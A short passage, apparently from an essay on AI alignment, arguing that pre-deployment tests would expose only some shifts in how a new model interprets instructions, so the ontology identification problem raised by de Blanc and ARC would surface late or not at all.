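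Companies test a new model before they rely on it, and those tests could reveal a change in how it interprets an instruction. Engineers who saw this often enough might ask what the instruction referred to in the old model and what it should refer to in the new one, which is close to asking how to do ontology identification. But the tests would reveal only disagreements in situations that someone had thought to include and for which someone knew the right answer. Most of the cases that led de Blanc and ARC to treat this as a separate problem don't meet those conditions, so feedback from failures would come late or not at all.
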